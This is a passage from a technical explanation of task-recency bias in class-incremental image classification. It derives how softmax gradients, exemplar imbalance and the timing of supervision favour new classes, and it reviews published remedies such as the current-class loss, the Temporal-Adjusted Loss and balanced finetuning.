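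where $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Gradient descent moves against the gradient. It therefore raises the correct class's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. Without old data, an old class is never the correct one. Its gradient is then always positive, as Guo, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning*, point out, and training tends to lower its score.

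Suppose the network classifies its first cow as a cat. The table shows one step of size 1, applied directly to the logits.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (old) | 3 | 0.81 | +0.81 | 2.19 | 0.60 |
| Dog (old) | 1 | 0.11 | +0.11 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Cow (new, correct) | 0 | 0.04 | −0.96 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Horse (new) | 0 | 0.04 | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

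The gradients sum to zero, so the logit of "cow" rises by exactly as much as the other three fall combined, and the two old classes account for 0.92 of that 0.96. "Dog" becomes more probable although its logit falls, because the logit of "cat" falls much further.

If the next picture shows a horse, the training step raises the score for "horse" and lowers the score for "cow". Over the whole task, each new class's score is therefore pushed both up and down, while the scores for "cat" and "dog" are only pushed down. The downward pushes on the old classes weaken as their probabilities approach zero, but they never reverse.

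### From the logits to the weights

Training changes the network's weights, and the logits follow. Since $o_k(x) = w_k^{\top} f(x) + b_k$, one step on image $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight vector and the constant of an old class $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = -\eta \, p_k(x) \, f(x), \qquad \Delta b_k = -\eta \, p_k(x)$$

The same weights also score every other image. If the features stay fixed, the logit of class $k$ on another image $x'$ changes by

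$$\Delta o_k(x') = -\eta \, p_k(x) \left( f(x)^{\top} f(x') + 1 \right)$$

The "+1" comes from the constant and lowers the logit equally for all images. The product $f(x)^{\top} f(x')$ is larger the more features the two images share. In a standard ResNet, a common type of image network, the last operations set negative values to zero and then average, so neither the features nor their product can be negative. Each training step on a picture of a cow therefore lowers the "cat" logit on pictures of cats too.

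For example, let $x$ be the cow from the table and $x'$ a cat, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a product of 1. On the cat picture, the logit of "cat" falls by 0.1 × 0.81 × 2 = 0.16, and the logit of "cow" rises by 0.1 × 0.96 × 2 = 0.19. The lead of "cat" over "cow" therefore shrinks by 0.35 after training on a single picture. This drop is largest for old images that resemble the new ones.

Vision transformers can have negative features, so a training step on new classes could raise an old class's logit on some old images. The step still lowers the constant $b_k$, if the head has one.

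Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the head separately by training it on features from a frozen, pretrained network. They wrote the logit as

$$o_k = \lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert w_k \rVert \cos \theta_k + b_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the class's weight vector. A class can thus win because its vector points towards the features, but also because its vector is long or its constant is large. After five CIFAR-10 tasks of two classes each, the last two classes had clearly longer vectors and larger constants than the other eight. During the last task, the constants of the two classes learned just before it had changed most. The gradient formula suggests why: a class loses in proportion to its probability, and the newest classes hold most of the probability when the next task begins. Because the features were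 frozen, drift in the feature extractor cannot explain the imbalance.

### Leaving the old classes out of the loss

A simple way to stop the push is to compute the softmax over the current task's classes only:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = -\log \frac{\exp(o_y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N^t} \exp(o_j)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cur}} = -\log \frac{\exp(o_y)}{\sum_{j \in C^t} \exp(o_j)}$$

The current-class loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cur}}$ does not include the old logits, so their gradient is zero and the old weight vectors do not change. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (Khawand and Colliaux, 2026) lists a version of this called the "labels trick", which computes the loss over only the classes in the current batch of images.

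The current-class loss compares new classes only with each other, so it does not determine how high their scores should be relative to those of old classes. Suppose that later in training, the logits for an image of a cow are 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog", 2 for "cow" and −2 for "horse". The current-class loss is only 0.02, because "cow" is far ahead of "horse", yet the network predicts "cat". Adding 5 to both new logits would correct the prediction without changing the loss. Adding 5 to the new logits on every image would also leave the loss unchanged, but the network would then misclassify many cats as cows.

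The current-class loss is the within-task prediction loss, $-\log P(y \mid x, k)$. The all-class loss adds the task-prediction loss. During training the correct task is always the current one, so a network can reduce this added term to zero by assigning every image to the newest task.

Masana and colleagues compared the two losses on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, without exemplars. They also tested networks with the feature extractor frozen after the first task, so that only the head kept learning. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

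| What trains after the first task | All-class loss | Current-class loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| Head only | 5.3 | 14.4 |

All the networks started with 80.7% accuracy on the first task. If a network learned every task that well but retained only the latest, its accuracy would be 80.7 / 9, or 9.0%, after nine tasks and 8.1% after ten. The whole network with the all-class loss scored 9.0% and 7.9%, so it had evidently retained almost nothing but the last task.

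The current-class loss added 2.2 points when the whole network trained and 9.1 points when only the head did. A plausible reason is that preserving the old weight vectors helps only while the features they were fitted to stay the same. Masana and colleagues describe finetuning with the current-class loss as a much stronger baseline. It is stronger in relative terms, but a network that recognised the last ten classes perfectly and nothing else would already score 10%. (This is also the version of finetuning behind their figures in the previous section.)

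In semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, the current-class loss has worked less well than ordinary cross-entropy, according to *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022). The "background" class complicates segmentation because objects from old classes can appear as background in new images.

The bias also doesn't depend on long training. Khawand and Colliaux divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and trained the network on each image once. Finetuning reached 3.7% accuracy, while perfect recognition of only the last five classes would give 5%. The same type of network reached 49.7% when trained on all classes together for 70 passes.

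### One class at a time

The bias is clearest when each task contains a single class. In *Continual Facial Expression Recognition* (2023), Churamani, Dimlioglu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise facial expressions, adding one at a time. On RAF-DB, a collection of about 15,000 photographs from the internet, they used seven expressions: neutral, anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The table gives accuracy over the classes learned so far, from 0 to 1. Finetuning, EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and LwF all gave the accuracies in the first row.

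| Classes learned | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning, EWC, Synaptic Intelligence, LwF | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Joint training | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The first row is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/7. On CK+, a smaller collection with eight expressions, the same four methods continued this pattern down to 0.12, or about 1/8. Rotating and flipping the training images to create more examples raised the final accuracy of joint training on RAF-DB to 0.64, but did not improve the other four methods.

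These fractions are exact because the researchers measured accuracy separately for each class and took the plain mean, so a class with few test images counted as much as one with many. A network that always predicts the same class gets that class entirely right and the others entirely wrong, so it scores exactly $1/n$ after $n$ classes.

Accuracy pooled over all images would have been different, because about 31% of RAF-DB's images show happiness and only about 2% show fear. A model that always answered "fear" after four classes would have scored far below 0.25, and one that always answered "happiness" after five would have scored well above 0.20.

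Unlike a score of $1/n$, the forgetting scores show that the class the network always chose was the newest one. They were 1.00 at every stage, so each earlier class had fallen from 100% accuracy, when it was new, to zero.

This outcome follows from the gradient. When every training image has the same label, the network can bring the all-class loss close to zero without using the image, by raising the new class's constant and lowering the others. EWC probably gave the weights little protection, because it estimates their importance from gradients, and these are close to zero once the network gives the right answer with near certainty.

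When a task has only one class, a softmax over the current task's classes always gives that class a probability of 1, so the loss is always zero and the network learns nothing from it. Masana and colleagues excluded single-class tasks from their survey because several methods train with a loss on the last task only.

### What a confusion matrix shows

Final accuracy doesn't show which classes the network predicts when it is wrong, so researchers often print a confusion matrix. It usually has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, with the correct predictions on the diagonal. Adding up the entries by task gives a smaller matrix that shows only which task's classes the network predicted. The one below uses invented figures for three tasks with 100 test images each.

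| True task | Predicted task 1 | Predicted task 2 | Predicted task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Task 2 | 5 | 30 | 65 |
| Task 3 | 1 | 3 | 96 |
| Total | 26 | 43 | 231 |

Each task supplied 100 images, but the network assigned 231 of the 300 to the last task, which is task-recency bias. Inter-task confusion alone would cause errors without this skew. For example, if the network assigned 60 images from each task to the correct task and 20 to each of the other two, it would make many errors but still assign 100 images to every task.

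Masana and colleagues show such matrices for CIFAR-100. After finetuning without exemplars, the predictions pile up in the columns of the last task.

We can't tell the cause from the pattern alone. It could come from large constants in the classification head, or from a feature extractor that now gives images of cats the features of cows.

### How the features shift

The loss also changes the feature extractor. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the features of image $x$ is

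$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f(x)} = \sum_k \left( p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y] \right) w_k$$

For the misclassified cow in the worked step, training therefore pushes the features in the direction

$$-0.81\,w_{\text{cat}} - 0.11\,w_{\text{dog}} + 0.96\,w_{\text{cow}} - 0.04\,w_{\text{horse}}$$

When a model that has already learned "cat" trains on images of cows, the features of those images move mostly away from the weight vector of "cat" and towards that of "cow". The same extractor processes all images, so the features of cats tend to move as well, especially those of cats that resemble cows. The push is strongest when new classes arrive, because the model then most often confuses new images with old classes and gives the new classes the least probability.

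With the current-class loss, the direction is $0.5\,w_{\text{cow}} - 0.5\,w_{\text{horse}}$. The features still move, but the loss no longer pushes them away from the old weight vectors. Experiments in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) support this account. In networks that also replayed exemplars, controlling the loss on incoming images prevented a drastic shift in the features. The resulting method compares incoming images only with the current classes.

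Training can also overwrite old features that don't help with the new task. In *PASS++*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a network that separates sofas from chairs by their legs. If it must next separate chairs from desks, legs no longer help, and the network may lose that feature. They distinguish this damage to the features from bias in the classifier, and argue that either is enough to create a mismatch between the two. Even if the weight vector for "sofa" doesn't change, it may fail because sofas no longer produce the features it was fitted to.

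Readjusting the old weight vectors becomes harder as the features drift. *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning* (2024) tested training the head on new images together with stored average features of the old classes. This balanced old and new classes when the features had moved little. When the extractor was allowed to change more, the old classes' weights failed to adapt to the change.

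### Why protecting the old network is not enough

EWC and distillation both limit how far a network moves from its earlier state, but neither specifies how large an old class's score should be compared with a new one's.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so raising all the new logits by 5 has the same effect as lowering all the old ones by 5. EWC can keep the old weight vectors nearly unchanged, but its penalty doesn't restrain the weight vectors and constants of new classes, because they played no part in earlier tasks. With the all-class loss, training can therefore raise the new logits until they exceed the old ones on most images.

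Distillation has a similar gap, since the form given earlier compares the old classes only with one another. If the logits of "cat" and "dog" on some image fall from 3 and 1 to −2 and −4, the probabilities over these two classes remain 0.88 and 0.12, so the distillation term doesn't change. Both logits can therefore fall below that of "cow" without any penalty.

Masana and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, show that protecting earlier learning does little to help a network choose the right task. The last column is again accuracy without the task label divided by accuracy with it, on the assumption that the same trained networks produced both figures. MAS, like EWC and Synaptic Intelligence, penalises changes to important weights.

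| Method | With task label | Without task label | Share for which the correct task wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 38.3% | 10.1% | 26% |
| EWC | 56.7% | 13.1% | 23% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 53.1% | 13.6% | 26% |
| MAS | 58.6% | 13.9% | 24% |
| LwF | 76.6% | 30.2% | 39% |

Protecting important weights raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points when the networks were given the task label, but without it they chose the right task only about a quarter of the time. LwF did better on both measures, but its networks still chose the wrong task for most of the images they could classify with the label.

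Even a network that forgot nothing would give poor results, Guo and colleagues argue, because inter-task confusion would remain.

*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2025) tested what happens when classes can return in later tasks. The networks first trained on 50 CIFAR-100 classes and then on 99 small tasks, in which every class, old or new, had a 15% chance of appearing. With the all-class loss, accuracy collapsed for finetuning, EWC and MAS alike. The networks lost classes roughly in proportion to how long ago they had last trained on them, with or without weight protection.

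Freezing the head's weights for absent classes removed much of the bias. Average incremental accuracy was then 36.2% for finetuning, 47.7% for EWC and 49.3% for MAS. Two given classes should appear together in about two of the 99 tasks (99 × 0.15²), so the current-class loss compares most pairs directly at some point, which probably contributes to these results. When classes never return and the network stores no examples, the loss never directly compares classes from different tasks.

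## Why the bias survives a memory of old examples

Training with an exemplar memory can raise the old classes' scores as well as lower them, because each stored picture of a cat raises the "cat" logit. In Masana and colleagues' confusion matrices for CIFAR-100, finetuning with 2,000 exemplars produced a clearly less biased classifier than finetuning without any. But much of the bias remains, and the most obvious reason is that the memory holds so few images of each old class.

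### How unequal the training data are

When CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks of ten classes, a fixed memory of 2,000 exemplars holds about 22 images of each of the 90 old classes in the last training stage. Each new class has 500 images, 22.5 times as many. The new classes are a tenth of all classes but supply 5,000 of the 7,000 training images.

The imbalance grows with each task because more classes share the same memory. The last column gives the natural logarithm of the ratio.

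| Training stage | Old classes | Exemplars per old class | Images per new class | Ratio | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | 10 | 200 | 500 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Task 5 | 40 | 50 | 500 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Task 10 | 90 | 22 | 500 | 22.5 | 3.1 |

A growing memory with 20 exemplars per class has a ratio of 25 at every stage from the second task on.

### From frequencies to logits

Most methods, according to Masana and colleagues, draw their training batches from the exemplars and the new images pooled together. A class's share of the training data, $\pi_y$, is then also its average share of the batches. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a training image $x$ belongs to class $y$ is

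$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\, \pi_y}{\sum_j P(x \mid j)\, \pi_j}$$

where $P(x \mid y)$ is the probability of drawing this image from class $y$. The average cross-entropy over the mix is lowest when the network's softmax probabilities equal these values. The logits of such a network are

$$o_y(x) = \log P(x \mid y) + \log \pi_y + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. For a new class such as "cow" and an old class such as "cat", the difference between the logits in the last stage is

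$$o_{\text{cow}}(x) - o_{\text{cat}}(x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{cow})}{P(x \mid \text{cat})} + \log 22.5$$

The first term reflects what is in the picture. The second is a bonus of about 3.1 that "cow" receives on every picture.

Suppose a picture is ten times as likely among cats as among cows, and no other class is plausible. If both animals were equally common, "cat" would have a probability of 10/11, or 0.91. A network fitted to the training mix, where cows outnumber cats 22.5 to 1, gives it 10 / (10 + 22.5), or 0.31, and predicts "cow". It predicts "cat" only if the picture is more than 22.5 times as likely among cats as among cows. Clear pictures of cats easily pass that threshold, so the bias mostly causes errors on ambiguous ones.

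The network's bias matches its training data, in which cows are 22.5 times as common as cats. The bias causes errors because the test set has 100 images of each class. Two methods correct for this mismatch by offsetting the logits according to class frequency. *D3Former* (2022) uses one frequency for all old classes and one for all new ones, while *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023) keeps re-estimating the frequencies from a sliding window of recent batches.

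### Where the derivation stops holding

The figure of 3.1 assumes that classes appear in each batch in proportion to their image counts. If half of every batch comes from the memory instead, then in the last stage each new class fills 5% of the batch and each old class 0.56%, so the ratio falls to 9 and the bonus to 2.2. The figure also assumes that the exemplars are typical of their class. Many methods instead pick images whose average features lie close to the class mean, a procedure called herding, and these may under-represent unusual cats. The derivation leaves out the term that distillation adds to the loss.

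Memorisation is the more serious problem. A network that trains on the same 22 cat images for dozens of passes can learn to give each one a probability close to 1 of being a cat. Its loss on cats is then almost zero, and would stay almost zero if cats counted 22.5 times as much. The class frequencies therefore have little influence on the fit, and the bonus on test images could be smaller or larger than 3.1.

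*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) examines what goes wrong in that case. It plots the features of two CIFAR-10 classes for a network whose memory held 1% of the old data. Many boundaries separated the stored images perfectly, but most were far from the boundary that separated the full classes. The training loss does not favor that boundary over the others.

Long training makes this worse because the features of each class's training images move closer to their mean, which leaves the head with very little information about how the class varies. 22 feature vectors can vary around their mean in at most 21 directions, whereas a ResNet-18 produces 512-dimensional feature vectors. A test image of a cat may differ from the stored cat images in any of the other directions.

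Lanzillotta and colleagues compared each network's accuracy with that of a new linear classifier trained on its frozen features. Small memories were enough to keep the old classes separable in the features. The network's own output layer needed far more stored examples to separate them, and the accuracy gap closed only when the memory approached the size of the full old dataset. This was true both for networks trained from scratch and for pretrained ones.

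They also describe a threshold effect, in which the features of old classes collapse towards the origin when those classes make up too small a share of the training data. Balancing the classes in each batch prevented this. But repeating the same 22 cats gives the network no new examples, so the boundary remains poorly determined.

The frequency argument therefore predicts the direction of the bias well but its size only roughly. It should be most accurate early in a sequence, when the memory still holds 100 or 200 images per class and the model can't memorise them as easily.

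### The trace in the classifier head

If the head carries such a bonus, it should show up in the weight vectors and constants. *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2019) examined both in a network trained with iCaRL on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and then on the other half. The new classes had markedly longer weight vectors and larger constants. Masana and colleagues plotted the same quantities for iCaRL with 2,000 exemplars and also found both higher for the last tasks.

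In *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) compared the lengths of the classes' weight vectors after each task, using CIFAR-100 split into five tasks of 20 classes and a memory of 2,000 exemplars. They fixed the constants at zero, so any bonus had to come from the weights. After the first task, when every class had the same number of images, the vectors were about the same length. After each later task, the new classes had much longer vectors than the old ones.

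They also counted the errors after the last task, when each new class had 20 times as many images as an old one. The test set contained 8,000 images of old classes and 2,000 of new ones.

| Training loss | Old images assigned to new classes | Old images assigned to a wrong old class | New images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4,027 | 1,333 | 314 |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 4,314 | 1,012 | 383 |

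When trained with cross-entropy alone, the network misclassified 5,360 images of old classes and assigned three quarters of them to new classes. If it had spread its errors evenly over all the wrong classes, only a fifth would have been assigned to new ones. Distillation made the network better at telling old classes apart, but it also led the network to assign even more images of old classes to new ones. Zhao and colleagues trace this to the distillation term, which leaves out the scores of the new classes.

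The length of a weight vector is only an indirect sign of the bonus. Zhao and colleagues point out that in a network with non-negative features, a large negative weight lengthens the vector but lowers the logit. They got better results by keeping the head's weights positive during training, which ties length more closely to the size of the logit. Adding the constants back made little difference to their method. This is consistent with the derivation, which determines how far apart the logits should be but not whether the weights or the constants produce that gap.

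### Equal counts, unequal forgetting

The number of training examples per class explains why accuracy is higher on new classes than on old ones, but not why it differs among the old classes, which all have the same number of exemplars. In *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, Ma and Zhu (2026) found that classes from early tasks had lower accuracy than classes from later tasks that were just as rare in the final training data. They consider it an oversimplification to blame the bias on class imbalance alone.

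They attribute this to timing. A training image is a positive example for its own class, whose logit it raises, and a negative example for every other class. If most of the positive examples for "cat" came long ago, the negative ones have had more time to take effect. To express this, they set $a_k[i] = +1$ if the image at training step $i$ belongs to class $k$ and $-1$ if it doesn't. The supervision strength of class $k$ after $s$ steps is

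$$Q_k[s] = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1} f[s-1-i]\; a_k[i], \qquad f[m] = \lambda^{m+1}, \quad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

The kernel $f[m]$ is the influence that an example still has after $m$ further steps. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each step halves it.

Suppose a network trains on two images of cats, then two of dogs, then two of cows, one image at a time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the six images have weights of 0.016, 0.031, 0.063, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, from oldest to newest. A class's supervision strength is the sum of the weights of its own images minus the sum of the weights of all the others. This gives −0.89 for "cat", −0.61 for "dog" and +0.52 for "cow", although each class had two images.

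Their theorem makes this general. Let $S_k[i]$ be the number of positive examples that class $k$ has had up to step $i$. If classes A and B have the same total by the end, and the kernel never increases with time, then

$$S_A[i] \geq S_B[i] \ \text{ for all } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad Q_A[s] \leq Q_B[s]$$

$Q_k$ equals twice the summed weights of the class's positive examples minus the summed weights of all examples, and the second sum is the same for every class. If we pair the positive examples of classes A and B in order, each of A's came no later than its counterpart in B, so it has decayed at least as much. With replay, the classes' total numbers of positive examples are not quite equal, since older classes have been through more stages of replay, but the large block of examples from a class's own task still dominates unless the decay is very slow.

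This is a theorem about $Q$ that follows from the decision to let influence decay. It doesn't show that $Q$ governs what a network predicts, and Ma and Zhu rely on experiments for that. Among old classes with equal numbers of exemplars, those with a low $Q$ had low recall (the share of a class's images that the network recognises) and high precision (the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct). The pattern appeared with plain replay and with several more elaborate methods.

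The invented confusion matrix from earlier shows the same pattern between tasks. The first task had a recall of only 20%, but 20 of the 26 images assigned to it were correct, a precision of 77%. The last task had a recall of 96% and a precision of 42%. A network biased against a class predicts it only when the evidence is strong. Any bias against early classes would have this effect, so the pattern confirms the bias but doesn't show that timing causes it.

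### The Temporal-Adjusted Loss

The remedy that Ma and Zhu propose weakens the downward push on classes that have had few recent positive examples. Their Temporal-Adjusted Loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAL}} = -\log \frac{\exp(o_y)}{\exp(o_y) + \alpha \sum_{k \neq y} w_k \exp(o_k)}, \qquad w_k = \left( \frac{Q_k}{Q_{\max}} \right)^{r}$$

Here $Q_{\max} = \lambda / (1 - \lambda)$ is the limit that $Q$ would approach if every image belonged to class $k$. The exponent $r$ sets how sharply the weight rises with $Q$. The factor $\alpha$ makes the loss equal to ordinary cross-entropy when all classes are equally common and evenly spread over time. For $r = 1$ and $C$ classes, $\alpha = 2C - 1$.

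The training procedure updates $Q$ along the way. One image at a time, the rule is

$$Q_k \leftarrow \lambda\,(Q_k + 1) \ \text{ for a positive example}, \qquad Q_k \leftarrow \lambda\,(Q_k - w_k) \ \text{ for a negative one}$$

Because negative examples now count only in proportion to $w_k$, $Q$ never falls below zero. A class with $Q = 0$ is excluded from the loss for images of other classes. In practice, the update happens once per batch, using each class's share of that batch, and adds less than 1% to training time on average.

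Ma and Zhu added the loss to iCaRL and to four newer methods that give the network extra capacity for new tasks. Each method had 20 exemplars per class. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for ten tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, Temporal-Adjusted Loss | ImageNet-100, cross-entropy | ImageNet-100, Temporal-Adjusted Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
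| iCaRL | 45.39 | 47.36 | 24.38 | 32.78 |
| FOSTER | 49.30 | 52.76 | 20.88 | 23.38 |
| MEMO | 51.70 | 52.85 | 34.98 | 37.28 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 50.75 | 53.82 | 40.28 | 42.62 |
| TagFex | 55.99 | 57.91 | 41.70 | 43.01 |

Final accuracy improved in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark, by 3.0 points on average. These combinations include the 20-task versions and a collection of food photographs.

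The largest gain is 8.4 points, for iCaRL on ImageNet-100. At test time, iCaRL classifies an image by comparing its features with the mean features of each class's exemplars, without using its trained head. A change in the loss can therefore help iCaRL only by improving the features, so the imbalance evidently damages the features as well as the head. Rescaling the head's weights after training would not have produced this gain.

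### How much of the gain comes from timing

These results show that the loss works, but they are weaker evidence that timing is what it corrects. With the settings used in the main experiments, $\lambda = 0.995$ and $r = 1$, the update rule has a simple steady state. If class $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the training images, its weight in the loss settles at

$$\alpha\, w_k = (2C - 1)\, \frac{p_k}{2 - p_k} \approx C\, p_k$$

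In the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, with 20 exemplars per old class, the weight is about 7.6 for a new class and 0.29 for an old one. It depends only on the class's frequency in the current stage, so two old classes with 20 exemplars each get the same weight, even if the network learned one in the first task and the other in the eighth.

$Q$ also reaches its steady state quickly. Any difference in $Q$ between two old classes shrinks by about 1% per batch. With batches of 128, one pass over the data takes 53 batches, so less than 1% of the difference remains after ten passes. The Temporal-Adjusted Loss therefore acts as a correction for frequency during most of a long training stage. Timing matters mainly at the start of a stage, when the classes of the preceding task still have a high $Q$ and get little protection.

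In the paper's own experiments with plain replay and 2,000 exemplars on CIFAR-100, cross-entropy reached 42.39%. The new loss with $r = 1$ reached 46.13% with $\lambda = 0.99$ and 45.44% with $\lambda = 0.9995$, although the second setting has a memory 20 times as long. The best accuracy, 47.64%, came from a $\lambda$ between these two. This also suggests that the exact timing of past examples is not important, since the length of the memory would probably have made more difference if it were. The exponent mattered more. With $r = 5$, accuracy fell below that of cross-entropy for every $\lambda$ tested.

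Ma and Zhu also tested the loss without incremental learning, by training networks once on five or ten classes of CIFAR or ImageNet. Accuracy still rose, by 0.4 to 3.5 points, so part of the gain in the incremental experiments may have nothing to do with old tasks. They suggest a mild regularising effect, or slight forgetting between batches when shuffling happens to place a class's images early in a pass.

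Ma and Zhu found that early classes still had much lower accuracy than recent ones in methods that already rescale the head to offset class imbalance. Correcting the imbalance between old and new classes does not make the old classes equal, because they differ among themselves. Besides having older positive examples, the early classes have been through more training stages, each of which changed the features, and the network has had more opportunity to memorise their exemplars.

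The authors acknowledge that a fixed exponential decay is a simplification. The right value of $\lambda$ may differ between tasks or change during training. An exponential also decays to zero, while a network may retain some of what it has learned. They add that the imbalance doesn't arise in methods that freeze a pretrained feature extractor, store no exemplars and leave old classes out of the loss, because each class then receives no positive or negative examples after its own task.

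### Unequal forgetting within a single task

Some old classes are forgotten much more than others, even when they arrived together. In *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) measured these differences for plain replay in 1,200 training stages on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They varied the class order, the number of classes per task and the size of the memory, which held 8%, 20% or 40% of each old class's images. Every old class had the same number of exemplars, and half of each batch came from the memory.

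They define the forgetting of a class as the accuracy it has lost since it was new, divided by its original accuracy. A class that falls from 80% to 40% has a forgetting of 0.5. In the second task, the forgetting of the most and least forgotten classes differed by 0.59 on average on CIFAR-100 and by 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet. All the old classes at that point came from the first task and had the same number of exemplars, so neither frequency nor order of arrival can explain the gap.

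Some of the gap is noise, because accuracy on a single class is measured on few test images (100 in CIFAR-100). But the more forgotten half of the classes had an average forgetting 0.25 to 0.28 higher than the other half, so the difference isn't confined to extreme classes.

In the third task, the old classes come from two different tasks, so when a class was learned could add to the differences in forgetting. In experiments with the same task sizes, the gap between the two halves went from 0.25 to 0.26 on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 0.27 on Tiny-ImageNet. The gap between the most and least forgotten classes grew from 0.55 to 0.62 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.66 to 0.71 on Tiny-ImageNet, but the extremes of a larger group tend to be further apart anyway. Over such a short sequence, learning the old classes at two different times added little to these differences.

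Tamajo and colleagues look for the cause in the gradients. For an old class $c$, let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on all its original training images. A training step that follows $g_c$ would preserve the class as well as possible. Any other contribution $v$ to the gradient interferes with the class to the extent that it points the opposite way:

$$I_c(v) = -\frac{v^{\top} g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert}$$

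They compute this only for the last layer, because the whole network would take too long, and sum it over checkpoints during training. They distinguish three sources of interference: the new classes, the mismatch between the old class's own exemplars and its full data, and the same mismatch in other old classes. The table gives the average rank correlation between each kind of interference and forgetting across the old classes, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

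| Source of interference | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The class's own exemplars | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| New classes | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Exemplars of other old classes | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| All three combined | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

The strongest predictor deserves some caution. If $\hat{g}_c$ is the gradient on the exemplars, the mismatch is $\hat{g}_c - g_c$. Once the network has memorised the exemplars, $\hat{g}_c$ is close to zero, and the interference becomes

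$$I_c(-g_c) = \frac{g_c^{\top} g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert} = \lVert g_c \rVert$$

This is the size of the gradient on the original images, which is large when the network does badly on them. The coefficient therefore partly measures forgetting as it happens, so its high correlation with forgetting at the end is unsurprising. The authors acknowledge that prediction doesn't establish a cause.

In a further experiment, Tamajo and colleagues repeated training stages with the same starting network, exemplars and random seed, and changed only the new classes. When the new classes interfered more strongly with an old class, that class's exemplars also tended to become poorer substitutes for its full data, with average correlations between 0.40 and 0.76. They conclude that new classes may cause forgetting partly by changing the network so that a few exemplars represent their class poorly. A simpler measure,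 how strongly the network mistook new images for the old class before training on them, worked moderately well in the second task but reached a correlation of only 0.25 in the third task on Tiny-ImageNet.

### What would separate the explanations

In all three explanations, training on images of new classes lowers the logits of old classes, and training on a few exemplars raises them again. The explanations differ in what determines how well the model retains an old class: the number of its exemplars, the time since its main training, or how well its exemplars represent the rest of the class when the model has to distinguish it from these particular new classes.

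The frequency and timing explanations of the bias overlap. Supervision strength is in effect a running count of a class's examples that gives recent ones more weight. The sliding window in *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* is another such count. When the counts cover only a short stretch of recent training, both give the class frequencies in the current stage, and the argument from Bayes' rule applies. Timing becomes a separate explanation only when the counts reach back over several tasks.

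One useful test would be to replace $Q_k$ in the Temporal-Adjusted Loss with the class's frequency in the current stage. If the gains stayed the same, timing would not be needed to explain them.

Another test would change the order of the old tasks while keeping the last task and the number of exemplars fixed. If timing matters, recall should be low at the same positions in the sequence, whichever classes occupy them. If the content of the classes matters more, the same classes should have low recall wherever they come. Ma and Zhu show lower accuracy for early ImageNet-100 classes, but their curves come from one fixed order, so they can't separate a class's age from its difficulty. Tamajo and colleagues did vary the order, and their runs with three tasks would allow a small version of the test, comparing the recall of classes from the first and second tasks. Recall would be a better measure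 than forgetting because the starting accuracies of the two tasks are not comparable.

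## Correcting the scores and the loss

A network with task-recency bias gives new classes logits that are too high relative to those of old classes. Some methods try to lower these logits after training, while others change the loss to try to prevent the imbalance. Most of the well-known methods of both kinds date from 2018 to 2021, and later systems have kept only some of their components.

### Training again on a balanced set

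*End-to-End Incremental Learning* (EEIL; Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues, 2018) proposed a second, shorter round of training after each task. The first round is ordinary replay with distillation and lasts 40 passes over the data. The learner then discards new images until every class has the same number, keeping those that herding ranks as most typical. It trains for another 30 passes on this balanced set, starting at a tenth of the original learning rate.

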